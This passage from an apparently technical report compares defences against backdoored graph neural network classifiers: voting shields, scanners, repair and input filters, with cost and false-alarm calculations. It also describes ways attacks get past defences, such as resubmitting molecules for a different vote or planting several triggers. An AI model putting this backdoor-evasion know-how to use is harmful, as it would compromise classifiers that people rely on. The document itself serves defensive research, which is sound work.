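GraphProt also draws new random subgraphs for each submission, so an attacker can resubmit the same molecule and may get a different answer. In the earlier 16-atom example, where the vote is right 93% of the time, ten submissions would produce at least one wrong answer about 52% of the time. The defender can prevent this by storing the first answer and returning it whenever the same molecule is resubmitted.

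The third calculation is about price. A Model X-ray scan takes 200,000 queries once, while a shield with $K$ votes adds $K-1$ queries to every prediction. The extra costs are equal after

$$N = \frac{200{,}000}{K-1}$$

| Votes per prediction | Setting | Predictions to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | GraphProt's default | 50,000 |
| 30 | The earlier GNNCert example | About 6,900 |
| 1,000 | GraphProt's certificate test | About 200 |

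A laboratory that screens 100 molecules a day would take 500 days to reach 50,000 predictions, while a fraud-detection service with a million queries a day would take 72 minutes. Scanning with five maps instead of 20 takes 50,000 queries and lowers GraphProt's break-even point to 12,500 predictions.

But a scan only detects a backdoor. If it finds one, the defender still has to shield, repair or replace the model, and the defender has to scan again whenever the provider updates the model. Model X-ray also hasn't been tested on graphs, so its lower overhead isn't yet a reason to choose it for a GNN.

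### A firm that rents a molecular classifier

This firm can use GraphProt or GNNCert. GraphProt-T is the better choice for molecules because GNNCert's subgraphs would contain very few bonds. The firm's bill rises fivefold. It should first check the vote's accuracy on whatever labelled compounds it has.

The other methods in the table either need access the firm lacks or have no graph version. The survey by Yang, Li and Li lists repairing GNNs through black-box access as an open problem.

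The firm could also add a rough filter by using one more query per molecule to classify the whole molecule, then comparing the result with the vote from the five subgraphs. If the whole molecule is classified as "benign" but the vote is "toxic", a chemist should look at it, because a working trigger would produce this pattern. Nobody seems to have tested the idea. Some clean molecules would also get conflicting results, since small pieces are harder to classify.

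The firm can also ask the provider who trained the model, what data they used, and whether anyone has scanned or repaired it. Reese and colleagues argue that no single safeguard is enough, and recommend these provenance checks alongside filtering and monitoring.

### A marketplace that checks uploaded models

A marketplace has the weights of every uploaded model but no triggered inputs. It shouldn't rely on test graphs from the uploader, because an attacker would choose graphs that don't expose the backdoor. Public datasets are safer where they fit the task.

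Scan time matters when the marketplace receives thousands of uploads. On CIFAR-100 image models and one graphics card, Su and colleagues measured 36 seconds per model for Model X-ray and about 41 minutes for Neural Cleanse. At those speeds, scanning 10,000 models would take about four days with Model X-ray and 281 days with Neural Cleanse. The marketplace could run Model X-ray on every upload and Neural Cleanse only on the flagged models. For the 585 alarms in the base-rate example, the Neural Cleanse scans would take about 16 days. But the second scan helps only if the two scanners make different mistakes, and a natural trigger might fool both.

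For GNNs this is still only a plan, because inversion failed to detect GTA in its one test on graphs. A marketplace could at least afford to train the clean and backdoored GNNs needed to set thresholds for each popular dataset.

When only 15% of alarms are correct, banning an uploader over a single alarm would be unfair. It makes more sense for the marketplace to withhold the model and ask for the training data, which would let it try the stronger training-time defences. If a model passes, the marketplace could suggest that buyers run it behind GraphProt.

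### An owner with the weights and a few clean graphs

*No Matter What You Do*, the paper on GCleaner, points out that discarding a compromised model isn't always practical, because obtaining a pre-trained replacement takes money and effort. An owner therefore has good reason to consider repair. An alarm that is right 15% of the time is too unreliable to support an accusation, but it may well justify a repair that lowers accuracy by a point or two.

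GraphNAD is a sensible first choice because it can't misidentify a real chemical pattern as a trigger and erase it. It also takes little compute. Zhang, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the teacher with ten passes over the clean graphs and trained the student with 30, on a desktop graphics card.

Testing the result is harder. If the owner keeps 20 of 60 clean graphs for testing, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about five percentage points even for a model that is 95% accurate, so a moderate loss of accuracy could go unnoticed.

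Shielding the repaired model guards against whatever the repair missed. The owner could also fine-tune the model on random subgraphs of the clean graphs so that it handles GraphProt's small samples better. Similar training improved an earlier voting method by Zhang, Jia and colleagues, but nobody has tried it with GraphProt.

An owner with at least 100 clean graphs could add MDTD. The following illustration uses the published AIDS results under GTA for MDTD and GraphProt-T on unrepaired models. It assumes that the two methods fail independently and that every trigger MDTD misses would otherwise work:

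| Arrangement | Triggered graphs that reach the target class, per 1,000 | Clean graphs held for a manual check, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Shield every graph | 142 | 0 |
| Filter, and hold flagged graphs | 37 | 129 |
| Filter, and shield only flagged graphs | 174 | 0 |
| Filter, hold flagged graphs and shield the rest | 5 | 129 |

Shielding only the flagged graphs is worse than shielding all of them, because the triggers that MDTD misses reach the model unshielded. The last arrangement is by far the safest, if someone can check 13% of the clean molecules by hand. After a repair, the owner would have to remeasure MDTD's clean distances, because changing the weights moves the decision boundary.

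### What would a combined test have to measure?

A useful test would give every defence the same clean and backdoored GNNs, the same few clean graphs and the same triggers. For each submitted graph, it would record whether the user finally got a right answer, a wrong answer or a request to wait for a manual check. The results on clean models would show how many errors come from the backdoor and how many from the defence.

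Separate scores can hide the weak point of a combination. Suppose backdoored models have an ASR of 88%, a repair lowers it to 5%, and a scanner that catches 90% of them decides which ones to repair. The average ASR is then

$$0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 88\% = 13.3\%$$

Most of this comes from the tenth of models that the scanner missed. Repairing every model would leave 5%, but it would also change the clean ones, so the test has to measure how much accuracy they lose. It should report that loss separately for each class, along with the number of queries and the computing time.

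The attacks should include some that break the defences' assumptions. Khan, Miah and Bi (2026) planted several triggers in one graph classifier, each with its own target class, and report in *BadImplant* that the attack withstood randomised smoothing and fine-pruning. A scanner that looks for a single enlarged class might miss such a model, and GCleaner might recover one trigger and leave the others.

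The organisers should also keep the test models secret so that developers can't tune their methods to those models. The TrojAI programme did this when testing scanners and ran a public leaderboard, but its final report lists no round for graph classifiers. A graph version would probably cost much less to run than the programme's rounds on large language models.
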